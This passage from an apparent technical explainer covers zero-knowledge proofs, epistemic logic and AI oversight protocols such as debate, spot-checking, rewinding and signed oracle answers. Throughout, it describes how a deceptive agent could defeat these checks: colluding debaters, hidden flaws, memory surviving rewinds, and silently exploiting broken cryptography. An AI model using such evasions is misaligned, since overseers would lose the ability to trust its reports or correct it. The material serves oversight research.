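3. If the guess was right, record H, the question and the renaming as a finished round. If it was wrong, return the verifier's program to where it was before this round and try again.

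Since the graphs are isomorphic, H looks the same whichever one it came from, so the verifier's question cannot depend on the guess. On average, half of the guesses are right, so simulating a twenty-round conversation takes about 40 attempts. The simulated conversations occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones, a property called perfect zero knowledge. Computational zero knowledge requires only that no efficient test can distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. Goldreich and colleagues prove that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with a short, easily checked written proof also has a computational zero-knowledge proof.

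A cheating prover can guess the question in the same way, but it cannot take back its wrong guesses. The verifier is convinced because it saw H before it chose the question, and the log does not record that order. Anyone could discard the wrong guesses and produce a perfect twenty-round log for two graphs that are not isomorphic. An overseer that receives the log of a zero-knowledge proof from another overseer therefore has no reason to believe the claim unless it trusts that overseer or questions the prover directly.

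### Zero knowledge in terms of knowledge

*An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009) reports that logicians had already described interactive proofs in logical terms. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle did so in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge* (1988), using a notion they called practical knowledge, which was intended for parties with limited computing power. But they left open whether a formula about knowledge could express zero knowledge.

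The 2009 paper proves that an interactive proof is computationally zero knowledge exactly when it is relation hiding, which roughly means that the verifier could already have produced before the conversation whatever it can produce afterward. *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it* (Wang, 2020) gives the definition and the idea of the proof.

The definition concerns relations R between the parties' initial states and some object y, where an efficient program can check whether y is a correct answer. In the graph example, y might be a renaming that turns G0 into G1. It might also be something the prover never mentioned, such as ten points of G0 that are all joined to each other. The protocol is relation hiding if the following is true for every such R and every efficient verifier, whenever the claim is true:

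If the verifier knows at the start that it will later be able to produce a correct y with probability at least λ, then it can already produce one with probability at least λ − ε.

Here ε is negligible, meaning that as the input gets longer, ε shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the input's length. If the proof is relation hiding, the conversation barely improves a verifier's chance of producing f. For example, a verifier with a 30% chance after the conversation already had a chance of almost 30% before it.

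Zero knowledge implies relation hiding. Suppose the verifier has a program that extracts a correct y from what it saw in the conversation. Before the conversation, the verifier can run the simulator and give the output to the same program. If the program succeeded noticeably less often than with a real conversation, checking y would distinguish real conversations from simulated ones, which zero knowledge rules out. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that zero knowledge protects a secret like f, provided the secret was already hard to find.

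The other direction requires constructing a simulator for an arbitrary efficient verifier. The proof defines a relation R for which the verifier can generate correct answers from what it sees in the conversation. Since the protocol is relation hiding, the verifier can also generate correct answers before the conversation starts. The proof then turns the program that does this into a simulator whose output no efficient test can distinguish from a real conversation.

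Even if a verifier could have produced the contents of a conversation beforehand, doing so might have taken it much longer than the conversation did. *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge* (Pass, 2006) describes a concern raised by Boaz Barak and Yehuda Lindell that, after an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, a verifier might have some chance of working out in one year what would have taken it 100 years before the proof. Pass proposes a stricter version of zero knowledge, in which the verifier could have reconstructed whatever it saw in about the same time as the conversation took it. The difference matters for facts that are merely tedious to find, such as correlations in a large public database.

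### What the overseer has to produce

In these accounts, knowing something means being able to produce something. This gives more useful versions of the guarantees in the previous section:

| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Detection | If the code is flawed, the overseer can produce an input on which it fails |
| Certification | If the code is sound, the overseer can produce a proof that it is |
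| Confidentiality | The overseer is no better at naming the employee who reported a problem than it was before the exchange |

The detection guarantee no longer holds for an overseer that never opens the file. An overseer can also gain knowledge without receiving a message, by buying a faster computer or searching for longer. Likewise, a secret protected only by encryption may not last, because somebody can store the messages and decrypt them when better methods exist. The graph protocol avoids this weakness because its simulated conversations match the real ones exactly, so nobody will ever learn anything about f from a stored log that they could not have worked out from the two graphs.

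The same idea applies to what an agent knows. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a machine that multiplies two primes, outputs the result and erases the primes. They suggest that the machine knew the factors if another efficient machine could use it to compute them, perhaps by running it again with changes to its memory. Fischer and Zuck also want to allow for such cases, where a party has an answer because of how it obtained the problem and not because it can solve problems of that kind.

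Pass describes the formal version, called a proof of knowledge. It requires an efficient program, the extractor, that can obtain the secret from any prover that convinces the verifier. In the graph protocol, the extractor lets the prover send H, saves a copy of the prover and asks about G0. It then restores the copy and asks about G1. If the prover answers both questions correctly, the extractor can work out f, even if the prover's memory does not contain f in any recognisable form.

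An overseer that can save and restore an AI agent could do the same. It would then have evidence of what the agent knows without relying on the agent's willingness to report it. But it would also learn the agent's secret, f, so the protocol protects f only from an overseer that cannot reset the agent in the middle of a round.

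## Interactive proofs and debate as oversight protocols

In the graph protocol, the overseer could check every answer itself, but an overseer of AI systems often can't. For example, it needs a lawyer's judgement to know whether a contract protects a client, and an experiment to know whether a drug binds to its target. Theorists model the lawyer or the experiment as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but cannot look inside.

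*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an AI system that writes a long contract and an overseer who has to decide whether it is acceptable. Suppose the contract has 1,024 clauses and the oracle is a lawyer who judges one clause at a time. Asking the lawyer about every clause of every contract would cost too much, so the overseer wants the AI system to prove its claim about the contract while the lawyer answers only a few questions.

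The classical theory of interactive proofs does not cover computations that depend on human judgment. Its most famous theorem says that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof turns each step of the computation into algebra, and nobody can do that to a lawyer's judgment. A result relativizes if it still holds when the computation can query an oracle, whatever the oracle is. The alignment team at AISI has argued that only results that relativize are relevant to AI safety.

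### Two agents arguing

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one solution in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two agents defend opposing claims and the overseer judges between them. A simple debate about the contract could go like this:

1. The first agent claims that exactly 1,000 of the 1,024 clauses are acceptable. The second agent disagrees.
2. The first agent splits the contract in half and gives a number for each half, such as 496 and 504.
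3. The second agent picks the half whose number it says is wrong.
4. They split that half in the same way, and so on. After ten splits only one clause is left, and the overseer asks the lawyer about it. The first agent wins if the lawyer agrees with it.

If the total of 1,000 is false, the number for at least one of the two halves is false too. A truthful second agent that knows the lawyer's views can therefore pick a half with a false number every time, until the first agent is defending a false answer about a single clause. If the total is true, a truthful first agent gives true numbers throughout and wins whichever half its opponent picks, and in both cases the lawyer answers only one question instead of 1,024.

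Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Their result relativizes, meaning that it still holds when the debaters and the judge can all query the same oracle. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

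Both versions assume that one debater is truthful. If the second agent wanted the overseer to accept a false total, it could pick a half whose number is true and lose on purpose. Two copies of a deceptive system might do this. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that overseers most need such protocols when they do not know whether they can trust any AI system. Debate also requires the two agents to be equally capable and to have a reason to argue properly. The 2018 paper acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

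In the contract debate, the second agent could tell which half had a false number, but in a long technical argument it may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the false step. A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding the flaw too well for its opponent to find, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which the second debater estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of pointing to the flaw. This protocol still needs two agents with opposing aims.

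### Why one untrusted agent is not enough in general

An overseer with a single untrusted agent cannot efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for random oracles, whose answers are chosen at random and fixed in advance. For some computations of t steps, the number of times the overseer must query the oracle grows in proportion to t, so using the agent saves it little work.

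The two-run method from earlier gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the question is whether the number of acceptable clauses is even or odd, the lawyer's answers are random, and the overseer may ask about 100 clauses. A cheating agent picks one clause at random, pretends that the lawyer gave the opposite answer about it, and otherwise follows the protocol honestly. Now compare two runs:

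1. In the first run, the lawyer's answer really is the one the agent uses. The agent is honest and its result is true, so the overseer has to accept it.
2. In the second run, the lawyer's answer is the opposite. Everything else is the same, so the agent's result is false and the overseer should reject it.
3. The agent sends the same messages in both runs. The overseer can tell them apart only by asking about the clause the agent picked, and nothing in the messages points to it.
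4. The overseer's 100 questions include that clause less than 10% of the time, so it accepts the false result more than 90% of the time.

More rounds of questions would not help, because the agent can answer all of them as an honest agent would in the first run. Limiting the agent's computing power would not help either, because cheating this way is no harder than being honest. A truthful second agent would help, because it could point the overseer to the changed clause.

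Barbara and colleagues proved their theorem while studying cryptographic proofs that verify other proofs, and Chen, Kalai and Xi applied it to AI oversight. The theorem rules out a method that works for every computation, but a method can still work for some kinds. The even-or-odd question is an extreme case because changing any single answer changes the result.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

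Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if 40% of the clauses are acceptable, the question "Are most of the clauses acceptable?" is robust, because an agent would have to lie about more than a tenth of the clauses to show a majority.

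The agent gives the overseer a full list of the lawyer's supposed answers, and the overseer has to check that the claimed result follows from the list and that the answers are genuine. The first check is an ordinary computation with no oracle, so the overseer can do it with an interactive proof. For the second check, the overseer picks a few clauses at random and asks the lawyer about them.

Suppose the computation is robust to 5% of its answers being wrong. If the agent's result is false, more than 5% of its answers must be wrong, so each random check has a probability below 0.95 of missing an error. The chance that 90 checks all miss is below 0.95⁹⁰, or just under 1%. The table gives the number of checks needed to keep this chance below 1% for other levels of robustness.

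| Wrong answers that a false result needs | Random checks |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | 21 |
| More than 5% | 90 |
| More than 1% | 459 |
| More than 0.1% | 4,603 |

These numbers do not depend on the length of the contract, so the saving is greatest for very large computations. The overseer gets a limit on the probability of error rather than knowledge (K_O), because every check in a run could still miss.

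Spot-checking only works if the agent has to fix its answers before it learns which ones the overseer will check. Otherwise it can tell the truth about the clauses the overseer picks and lie about the rest. Chen, Kalai and Xi offer two ways of holding the agent to its list:

- **Checksums.** The agent first sends a short numerical summary of its list and later proves that what it says agrees with the summary. If some questions depend on earlier answers, each layer of questions needs its own proof. This version works however much computing power the agent has.
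- **Hashing.** The agent sends a short fingerprint of the list, which a hash function produces. The agent could switch lists later only if it found two lists with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers believe would take far too long. This version is faster and takes a fixed number of rounds, but an agent that could break the hash function could cheat.

An honest agent can also fail a spot-check. In the theorems, the agent can query the oracle itself, so its answers always match. In practice, an AI system would probably predict the lawyer's answers, since the protocol is meant to avoid asking the lawyer about every clause. If its predictions were right 99% of the time, it would pass all 90 checks only about 40% of the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to catch a cheating agent.

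A more serious question is whether the computations that matter are robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that human judgement is error-prone, so a result that depends on a few answers is not very meaningful. Their argument is convincing for averages and majority votes, but a client usually wants to know that every clause is acceptable, and one bad clause makes that false. A deceptive agent that planted a single bad clause would have to lie about only one answer in 1,024.

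One proposal is to make computations robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help much with a single bad clause. If five lawyers judge each of 1,024 clauses, there are 5,120 answers, and the agent has to falsify only three of them to change the majority on the bad clause. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one falsified answer, the overseer would need to check about 4,000 answers, which is more work than asking one lawyer about every clause.

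Chen, Kalai and Xi also have a protocol for computations that are not robust, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. One question to the oracle is then enough, because two different low-degree polynomials agree in very few places. For example, two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the agent commits to the wrong one, a check at a point chosen at random from a million will miss the difference with probability at most 1 in 100,000. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but there is no obvious way to do this for the judgments of a human expert such as a lawyer. Chen, Kalai and Xi see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning system could learn to imitate.

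### Rewinding the agent

An overseer that runs the agent on its own computer can hold it to its answers without checksums or hashing. It saves a copy of the agent and restores it after each question, much as the extractor did in the graph protocol. Guan and colleagues turn this into an oversight protocol, which for the contract works roughly as follows:

1. The agent works out the lawyer's answers and the result, and stores its working.
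2. The overseer saves a copy of the agent in this state.
3. The overseer asks for one entry of the stored working, notes the reply and restores the saved copy.
4. It repeats step 3 for each entry it needs, then asks the lawyer about the clauses it has sampled.

Without rewinding, an agent that had answered a question about clause 7 could take that into account when answering one about clause 300. After a rewind, it has no record of the first question, so its reply depends only on its saved state and the current question. Each possible question therefore has one fixed reply. These replies form a list that the agent fixed before the first question, and the overseer can spot-check it as before. If the agent chooses its replies at random, the saved copy must include the random numbers it will use.

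The overseer also has to check that the result follows from the answers, without repeating the whole computation. So the agent stores its working in a redundant code that lets the overseer detect a false step by reading only a few entries.

The protocol still requires a robust computation, and the number of questions to the oracle is proportional to 1/ε. Unlike the hashing version, it uses no cryptography and works against an agent with unlimited computing power. After the overseer reads the program once, the time it needs depends mainly on the length of the input and output, not on the size of the computation.

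Guan and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee fails if any memory survives the rewind. An agent that could write to a file outside the saved copy could note that the overseer had asked about clause 7, then read the note after the rewind and adapt its next answer. It could do the same by editing a web page or messaging another agent. The overseer also benefited from the agent's forgetting in the game with hidden tests, but an AI agent that does useful work often has files, tools and internet access, which the overseer would have to remove or rewind too.

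Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the oracle. The classifier, modelled on the judge in a 2018 debate experiment, predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is right only 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and reports whether a majority of the predictions favour a given digit.

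The experiment used 50 images, with between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets of pixels for each. The soundness error, meaning the highest chance that a cheating agent gets a false result accepted, was 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The overseer asked the oracle a median of about 76 questions, and this number hardly changed with the size of the computation. So few questions were enough because the computations were very robust, meaning that a false result typically needed about 31% of the answers to be wrong. The chance that 77 random checks all miss the wrong answers is then less than one in two trillion.

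The saving in time was smaller. The overseer became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The agent took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. But the oracle's answers came from a table prepared in advance, so each one took almost no time. The number of questions matters much more when the oracle is slow or expensive.

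Guan and colleagues report runs only with an honest agent, so the experiment shows how much work the protocol takes but not how well it resists cheating. They also chose images for which the computation was robust. They acknowledge that the overseer did not really need the agent here, because it could have estimated the majority itself by asking the oracle about roughly the same number of random sets. An agent becomes useful when the computation does more than count the oracle's answers, or when later questions depend on earlier answers.

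### Checking a claim about secret data

Sometimes the overseer should not see the data behind a claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, by Alessandro Chiesa, Ziyi Guan and Burcu Yıldız, gives the example of an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. Checking the assessment requires a physician's judgement of the records, but the employer should learn only the conclusion.

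If secure encryption exists, every claim with a short, easily checked written proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. That result applies when the check is an ordinary computation, but here somebody has to show the secret to an oracle. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that no general zero-knowledge method exists for such claims, even if the overseer can take much longer than the original computation and ask the oracle as many questions.

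Their proof can be restated as a drug-testing example. An agent claims to have a molecule that passes 100 laboratory tests and wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible molecules, and each test result is a random bit. The laboratory can test a molecule only after being told its structure. With about 37% probability, no molecule passes all 100 tests.

Suppose a cheating agent picks a molecule at random, pretends it passed every test, and otherwise follows the protocol honestly. If the molecule really had passed, the agent would send the same messages and the overseer would have to accept the claim. The two cases differ only in the laboratory's results for that molecule, so the overseer has to ask the laboratory about it to tell them apart. The overseer can do this only if it knows the molecule's structure. An overseer that can catch the cheating agent therefore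 also learns the structure of an honest agent's molecule.

In general, this result rules out both zero-knowledge protocols and protocols that leak part of the secret but not enough for the overseer to recover a molecule that passes. The proof assumes that test results are random. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so a specialized protocol might still exist for some tests.

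A second debater reduces the work of checking but does not protect the secret. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the overseer. If only the first debater knows it, the overseer could run a copy of the honest opponent. The overseer and that copy can then be treated as a single overseer facing a single agent, so the impossibility result applies. This argument requires the honest opponent to be efficient, as it is in doubly-efficient debate.

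### Signed answers

The impossibility proof depends on the overseer having to query the oracle to check whether an answer is genuine. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız remove this need by having the oracle sign its answers, as Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer did for random oracles in 2010. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

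In the drug example, the laboratory signs each result together with the structure it tested. The agent keeps these signed results and gives the overseer a zero-knowledge proof that it has a molecule and a set of signed results showing that the molecule passed every test. Checking this claim from the molecule and the signed results is an ordinary computation, so the usual zero-knowledge methods work. The overseer needs the laboratory's public key but doesn't have to ask the laboratory about any molecule. The method works for every oracle computation, robust or not, and needs no second agent. It assumes that a collision-resistant hash function exists, meaning one for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

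The overseer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep its key private. The signer also sees every question, so the secret is hidden from the overseer but not from the laboratory or physician. For a database, the signer could be trusted hardware.

Signatures also make the oracle do more work. An agent facing spot-checks can predict most of a lawyer's answers, but it cannot predict a signature, so the lawyer would have to judge and sign all 1,024 clauses. The method therefore suits an oracle that is easy to query, such as a database, or an expert who has to do the work anyway.

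A signature shows that the physician gave a certain answer about certain records, but not whose records they were. An agent could invent a healthy patient, obtain a signed opinion and prove that it has one. Preventing this requires a claim that ties the records to the employee, perhaps through a hospital's signature. The theorem also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A real physician might change their mind, so an agent could ask about the same records several times and keep only the answer it wanted.

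### Comparing the assumptions

In the table, 1/ε is larger when the computation is less robust, and d is the number of layers of questions that depend on earlier answers. The third column ignores constants and smaller factors.

| Method | What the overseer assumes | Its questions to the oracle | Secure if the agent has unlimited computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One of two equally capable agents is truthful | Few | Yes |
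| Spot-checks with checksums | The computation is robust | d/ε | Yes |
| Spot-checks with hashing | The computation is robust and the agent cannot break the hash function | 1/ε | No |
| Low-degree oracle | The oracle is a simple polynomial and the agent cannot break the cryptography | 1 | No |
| Rewinding | The computation is robust and no memory survives a rewind | 1/ε | Yes |
| Signed answers | The signer is trustworthy and the agent cannot break the cryptography | None, apart from getting the public key | No |

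An overseer that wants to catch a single bad clause can use debate or signed answers, but not the methods that assume a robust computation. Debate requires an agent the overseer can trust to be truthful, and signed answers require an expert who will judge every clause. Signed answers are also the only method that keeps the data secret in general.

### Agents that may break the cryptography

The last column of the table distinguishes statistical from computational soundness. With statistical soundness, a cheating agent almost always fails, whatever its computing power. With computational soundness, the overseer is safe only from agents that cannot solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

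Recent events make the second kind look riskier. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, through unreleased AI systems they were testing. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

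The protocols above treat the agent as the potential attacker, and the agent may be the kind of system that finds weaknesses in the hash functions they rely on. The announcement doesn't imply that anyone has broken these functions. But an agent that had found a weakness could use it without telling anyone, and the overseer would see a proof that passed every check.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, and signed answers do not require HAWK, because signatures can be built from hash functions alone. Guan and colleagues also cite AI-discovered results from October, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.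 If they are correct, these results also lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Guan and colleagues give such results as a reason to avoid cryptographic assumptions in oversight.

Statistical soundness can also make proofs faster to produce. In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues took Flock, an existing proof system for ordinary computations without an oracle, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. The agent then produced proofs 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. One reason is that an agent in the original system can make any number of attempts at a false proof before sending one, so the system needs a large safety margin. With rewinding, a cheating agent gets one attempt per run, and the overseer sees it fail.

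Rewinding replaces a mathematical assumption with the practical one that the overseer controls the agent's computer. This assumption can also fail, since a configuration error like the one that connected Claude to the internet during Anthropic's evaluations would give the agent somewhere outside that computer to keep notes. But the overseer can at least test and improve the agent's isolation, whereas it may have no way to find out what the agent has discovered about a hash function.

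With signed answers, an agent that could break the hash function might be able to prove false claims to the overseer from then on. But the method's secrecy is statistical, so a stored transcript would still reveal almost nothing about the medical records or the molecule, even to somebody with unlimited computing power.

### True claims from a deceptive agent

All of these protocols certify an output rather than the agent's goals. By completeness, a deceptive agent that has written a good contract can convince the overseer as easily as an honest one. In the code example, the overseer gets strong evidence for s but still cannot tell hs from ds. Debate has the same limitation, because an agent that makes only true claims will not lose to a truthful opponent, whatever it plans to do later.

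Each protocol starts from a computation that would settle the claim if somebody ran it in full with the oracle's help. For the contract, the computation is to ask the lawyer about every clause. Nobody has a comparable procedure, even a very slow one, for settling whether an agent's goals are safe, so the overseer can't use these protocols to have the agent prove that they are. If researchers found such a procedure, perhaps based on examining the agent's internal workings, these protocols might reduce the work needed to run it.

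The certificate also covers only what the oracle judges. Suppose the agent has drafted a clause that harms the client, but so cleverly that lawyers approve it. The claim "the lawyer would approve every clause" is still true, so the agent can prove it honestly under any of these protocols, and a truthful opponent in a debate would have to agree.

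## Checking protocols by machine and the record in security

Most epistemic models so far have been small enough to check by hand. Real protocols can have millions of possible runs, and people who check them by hand miss some. An epistemic model checker is a program that takes a description of a protocol and a formula that may contain K, and checks whether the formula is true in every run. Security researchers have reasoned about protocols in terms of knowledge and belief since the 1980s, so their field has a long record of what these methods catch and miss.

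### How an epistemic model checker works

The program follows the definition of knowledge step by step:

1. It computes every state that the protocol can reach from the permitted starting states.
2. For each party, it groups together the states in which that party has observed the same things.
3. It works through the formula from the inside out. It marks the states where p is true, then marks a state with K_O p if every state in the overseer's group has the mark p.
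4. It reports whether the whole formula holds. If not, it can often show a run in which the formula fails.

Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so listing them one by one soon becomes impossible. Many tools store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, graphs that shorten a table of true and false entries by merging repeated parts.

### Three reviewers, run by run

The earlier protocol in which three reviewers reveal whether one of them objects, but not which one, is known as the dining cryptographers protocol. It is a standard test for model checkers. Let c12 be 1 if the coin that reviewers 1 and 2 share lands tails, and 0 if it lands heads. Let p1 be 1 if reviewer 1 objects. If 1 stands for "different" and 0 for "same", the announcements are:

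d1 = c12 ⊕ c13 ⊕ p1

d2 = c12 ⊕ c23 ⊕ p2

d3 = c13 ⊕ c23 ⊕ p3

The symbol ⊕, called XOR, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all three announcements makes each coin appear twice, and x ⊕ x is always 0, so the coins cancel:

d1 ⊕ d2 ⊕ d3 = p1 ⊕ p2 ⊕ p3

At most one reviewer objects, so the result is 1 if somebody objects and 0 if nobody does.

To check that the announcements do not reveal who objects, a model checker goes through 32 runs. The three coins can land in eight ways, and for each of these the objector may be any of the three reviewers or nobody. Pucella gives the formula for MCK, one of the main epistemic model checkers. For reviewer 1, it requires that the following is true at the end of every run:

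¬p1 → K_1(nobody objects) ∨ (K_1(p2 ∨ p3) ∧ ¬K_1 p2 ∧ ¬K_1 p3)

If reviewer 1 does not object, then either it knows that nobody objects, or it knows that one of the others objects but not which one. In six runs, reviewer 1 does not object and sees two heads, but it cannot see the coin that the other two share.

| Reviewers 2 and 3 announce | Runs that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Nobody objects, hidden coin heads |
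| 1 and 1 | Nobody objects, hidden coin tails |
| 1 and 0 | Reviewer 2 objects and the coin is heads, or reviewer 3 objects and it is tails |
| 0 and 1 | Reviewer 2 objects and the coin is tails, or reviewer 3 objects and it is heads |

The formula is true in every row. The other results for reviewer 1's coins give the same pattern, and the formula is trivially true when reviewer 1 objects, so it holds in all 32 runs.

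An overseer who hears only the announcements knows less than the reviewers. Each set of announcements that signals an objection fits six runs, two for each possible objector. Any of the reviewers could therefore have objected, which Pucella calls total anonymity. Minimal anonymity requires only that the overseer not know who objected, so the overseer could still narrow the list to two reviewers.

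The formula doesn't account for probability. Suppose every coin lands heads 99% of the time. All 32 runs are still possible, so the model checker still reports success. But if only reviewer 1 announces "different", an overseer that thought all three equally likely to object can now be 98% sure that reviewer 1 objected. *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics* (Wang, 2010) also questions whether a message is anonymous when one person sent it in 99 of the 100 runs an observer considers possible.

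### Sharing a secret in public

In the Russian cards problem, Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards, but Eve hears everything they say and must not learn who holds any card except her own.

Suppose Alice has 0, 1 and 2, Betty has 3, 4 and 5, and Eve has 6. The epistemic model starts with 140 worlds, one for each possible deal. Alice announces that her hand is one of these seven:

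012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236, 245

This leaves 28 worlds. Betty holds 3, 4 and 5, and the only hand on the list without any of those cards is 012, so she knows Alice's hand. Eve can rule out the three hands that contain her own card, which leaves 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each of the cards 0 to 5 appears in exactly two of these four hands, so Eve does not know whether Alice has it. Betty then announces that Eve has card 6. Eve learns nothing from this, but Alice can now work out Betty's hand.

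A message that looks just as safe can reveal the secret. Suppose Alice had said, "Either I have 0, 1 and 2, or Betty does." If an outsider who could see every card announced this, Eve would be left with two possibilities. But Alice can honestly say it only if she knows it is true. If she held 3, 4 and 5, she could not know that Betty had 0, 1 and 2, because Betty might have card 6. Eve can therefore conclude that Alice has 0, 1 and 2. To find this leak, a modeller has to write the message as K_A φ, meaning that Alice knows φ, rather than as φ alone.

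### MCK, MCMAS and SMCDEL

The three tools in the table take different kinds of description. MCK and MCMAS date from the 2000s, and Malvin Gattinger and colleagues introduced SMCDEL in 2015.

| | MCK | MCMAS | SMCDEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller writes | A program for each party and for its environment | Each party's local states, possible actions and rules for changing state | The starting epistemic model, and the announcements or other events |
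| A party cannot tell apart | States where its observations match, with a choice of how much it remembers | States where its local state is the same | Worlds that agree on the facts it observes, updated after each event |
| Besides K, formulas can describe | What happens over time | What happens over time and what a group can bring about | What is true after a given event |

MCK can also fill in missing conditions in an unfinished protocol. SMCDEL suits the Russian cards problem well because the protocol there is a short series of announcements. Researchers have used that problem to compare MCK and MCMAS with DEMO, an earlier tool for dynamic epistemic logic.

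Dynamic epistemic logic has difficulty modelling encryption. Suppose an overseer stores an encrypted test result and later receives the key, which lets it tell whether the result is a pass or a fail. The product update separates two worlds only if the overseer could already tell them apart or can tell apart the events that occur in them. Here the same key arrives in both worlds, so in the model the overseer still cannot distinguish them. Wang notes that a modeller can split the event in two, one for a key that opens a pass and one for a key that opens a fail, but that other protocols might need infinitely many such events.

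Tools that derive the links from local states have a different weakness. Suppose the overseer and the agent start with the same files in two worlds, but the worlds differ in whether the overseer suspects the agent of having a password. The overseer's files match, so the tool treats the two worlds as indistinguishable to the overseer. The modeller has to add an artificial marker to the overseer's local state to distinguish them.

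A modeller using any of these tools may be unsure how much a party observes. Dechesne and Wang, in *Dynamic epistemic verification of security protocols*, give a rule for choosing a safe assumption. To guarantee that a party will know something, the modeller assumes that it observes less than it might, and to guarantee that it will not know something, the modeller assumes that it observes more.

Their own example is a protocol for finding out whether somebody knows a secret without revealing the secret. An overseer might use it to check whether an agent has obtained a leaked password s. The overseer sends the hash h(s). A responder that has s returns h(h(s), s), which it could not compute without s, and one that lacks s returns a marker meaning "no". But an agent that has the password can also return "no", so the overseer can never use the protocol to show that the agent lacks it.

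### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties on a network confirm each other's identity. Anyone can encrypt a message for Alice with her public key, but only Alice can read it. Each party also picks a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once. The core of the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends Betty her name and her nonce n_A, encrypted for Betty.
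2. Betty sends Alice n_A and her own nonce n_B, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends Betty n_B, encrypted for Betty.

Only Betty could have read n_A in the first message, so Alice concludes that she is talking to Betty. Betty reasons the same way about Alice when n_B comes back.

Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham made this kind of reasoning formal in 1989 with BAN logic, which they named after their initials. Three of its rules, slightly simplified, are:

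- **Source:** if a message arrives encrypted with a key that only you and Alice have, and you did not send it, then Alice said what it contains.
- **Honesty:** if Alice said something recently, she believes it.
- **Jurisdiction:** if Alice believes something on which she is an authority, you can believe it too.

The rules apply to statements, but the protocol's messages contain only names and numbers. An analyst must first "idealise" the protocol by replacing each message with the statement it is supposed to convey. Alice's last message, the number n_B, becomes a statement that she and Betty share a secret. Using such rules, Burrows, Abadi and Needham derived that each party ends up with the right beliefs about the other.

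### Lowe's attack

In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that the protocol fails if a registered user of the network is dishonest. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary conversation with such a user, Isabel:

1. Alice sends Isabel her name and n_A, encrypted for Isabel.
2. Isabel decrypts this, encrypts it again for Betty and sends it to her, posing as Alice.
3. Betty replies with n_A and n_B, encrypted for Alice. Isabel cannot read this, but she passes it on to Alice.
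4. Alice sees her own nonce come back, as she expected from Isabel. She sends n_B to Isabel, encrypted for Isabel.
5. Isabel now has n_B, so she encrypts it for Betty and sends it to her.

Betty has received exactly what she would have received from Alice. Some of her conclusions are true and others are false:

| Betty's conclusion | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| Alice decrypted Betty's reply | Yes |
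| Alice is taking part in the protocol | Yes |
| Alice means to talk to Betty | No |
| Only Alice and Betty have n_B | No |

The conclusion of the BAN proof was that Betty believes Alice regards the nonces as a secret between the two of them. During the attack, Alice regards them as a secret between herself and Isabel, although she has not lied. The idealised version of her message mentioned Betty, but the real message was only a number, which Isabel could reuse. One premise of the proof was also that Betty's nonce was a secret between her and Alice, which stopped being true when Alice sent it to Isabel.

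Burrows, Abadi and Needham had limited their analysis to trustworthy parties, so their proof did not show that Betty knows she is talking to Alice in a system with dishonest users. She does not know this, because her local state is the same in Lowe's attack as in a normal run with Alice.

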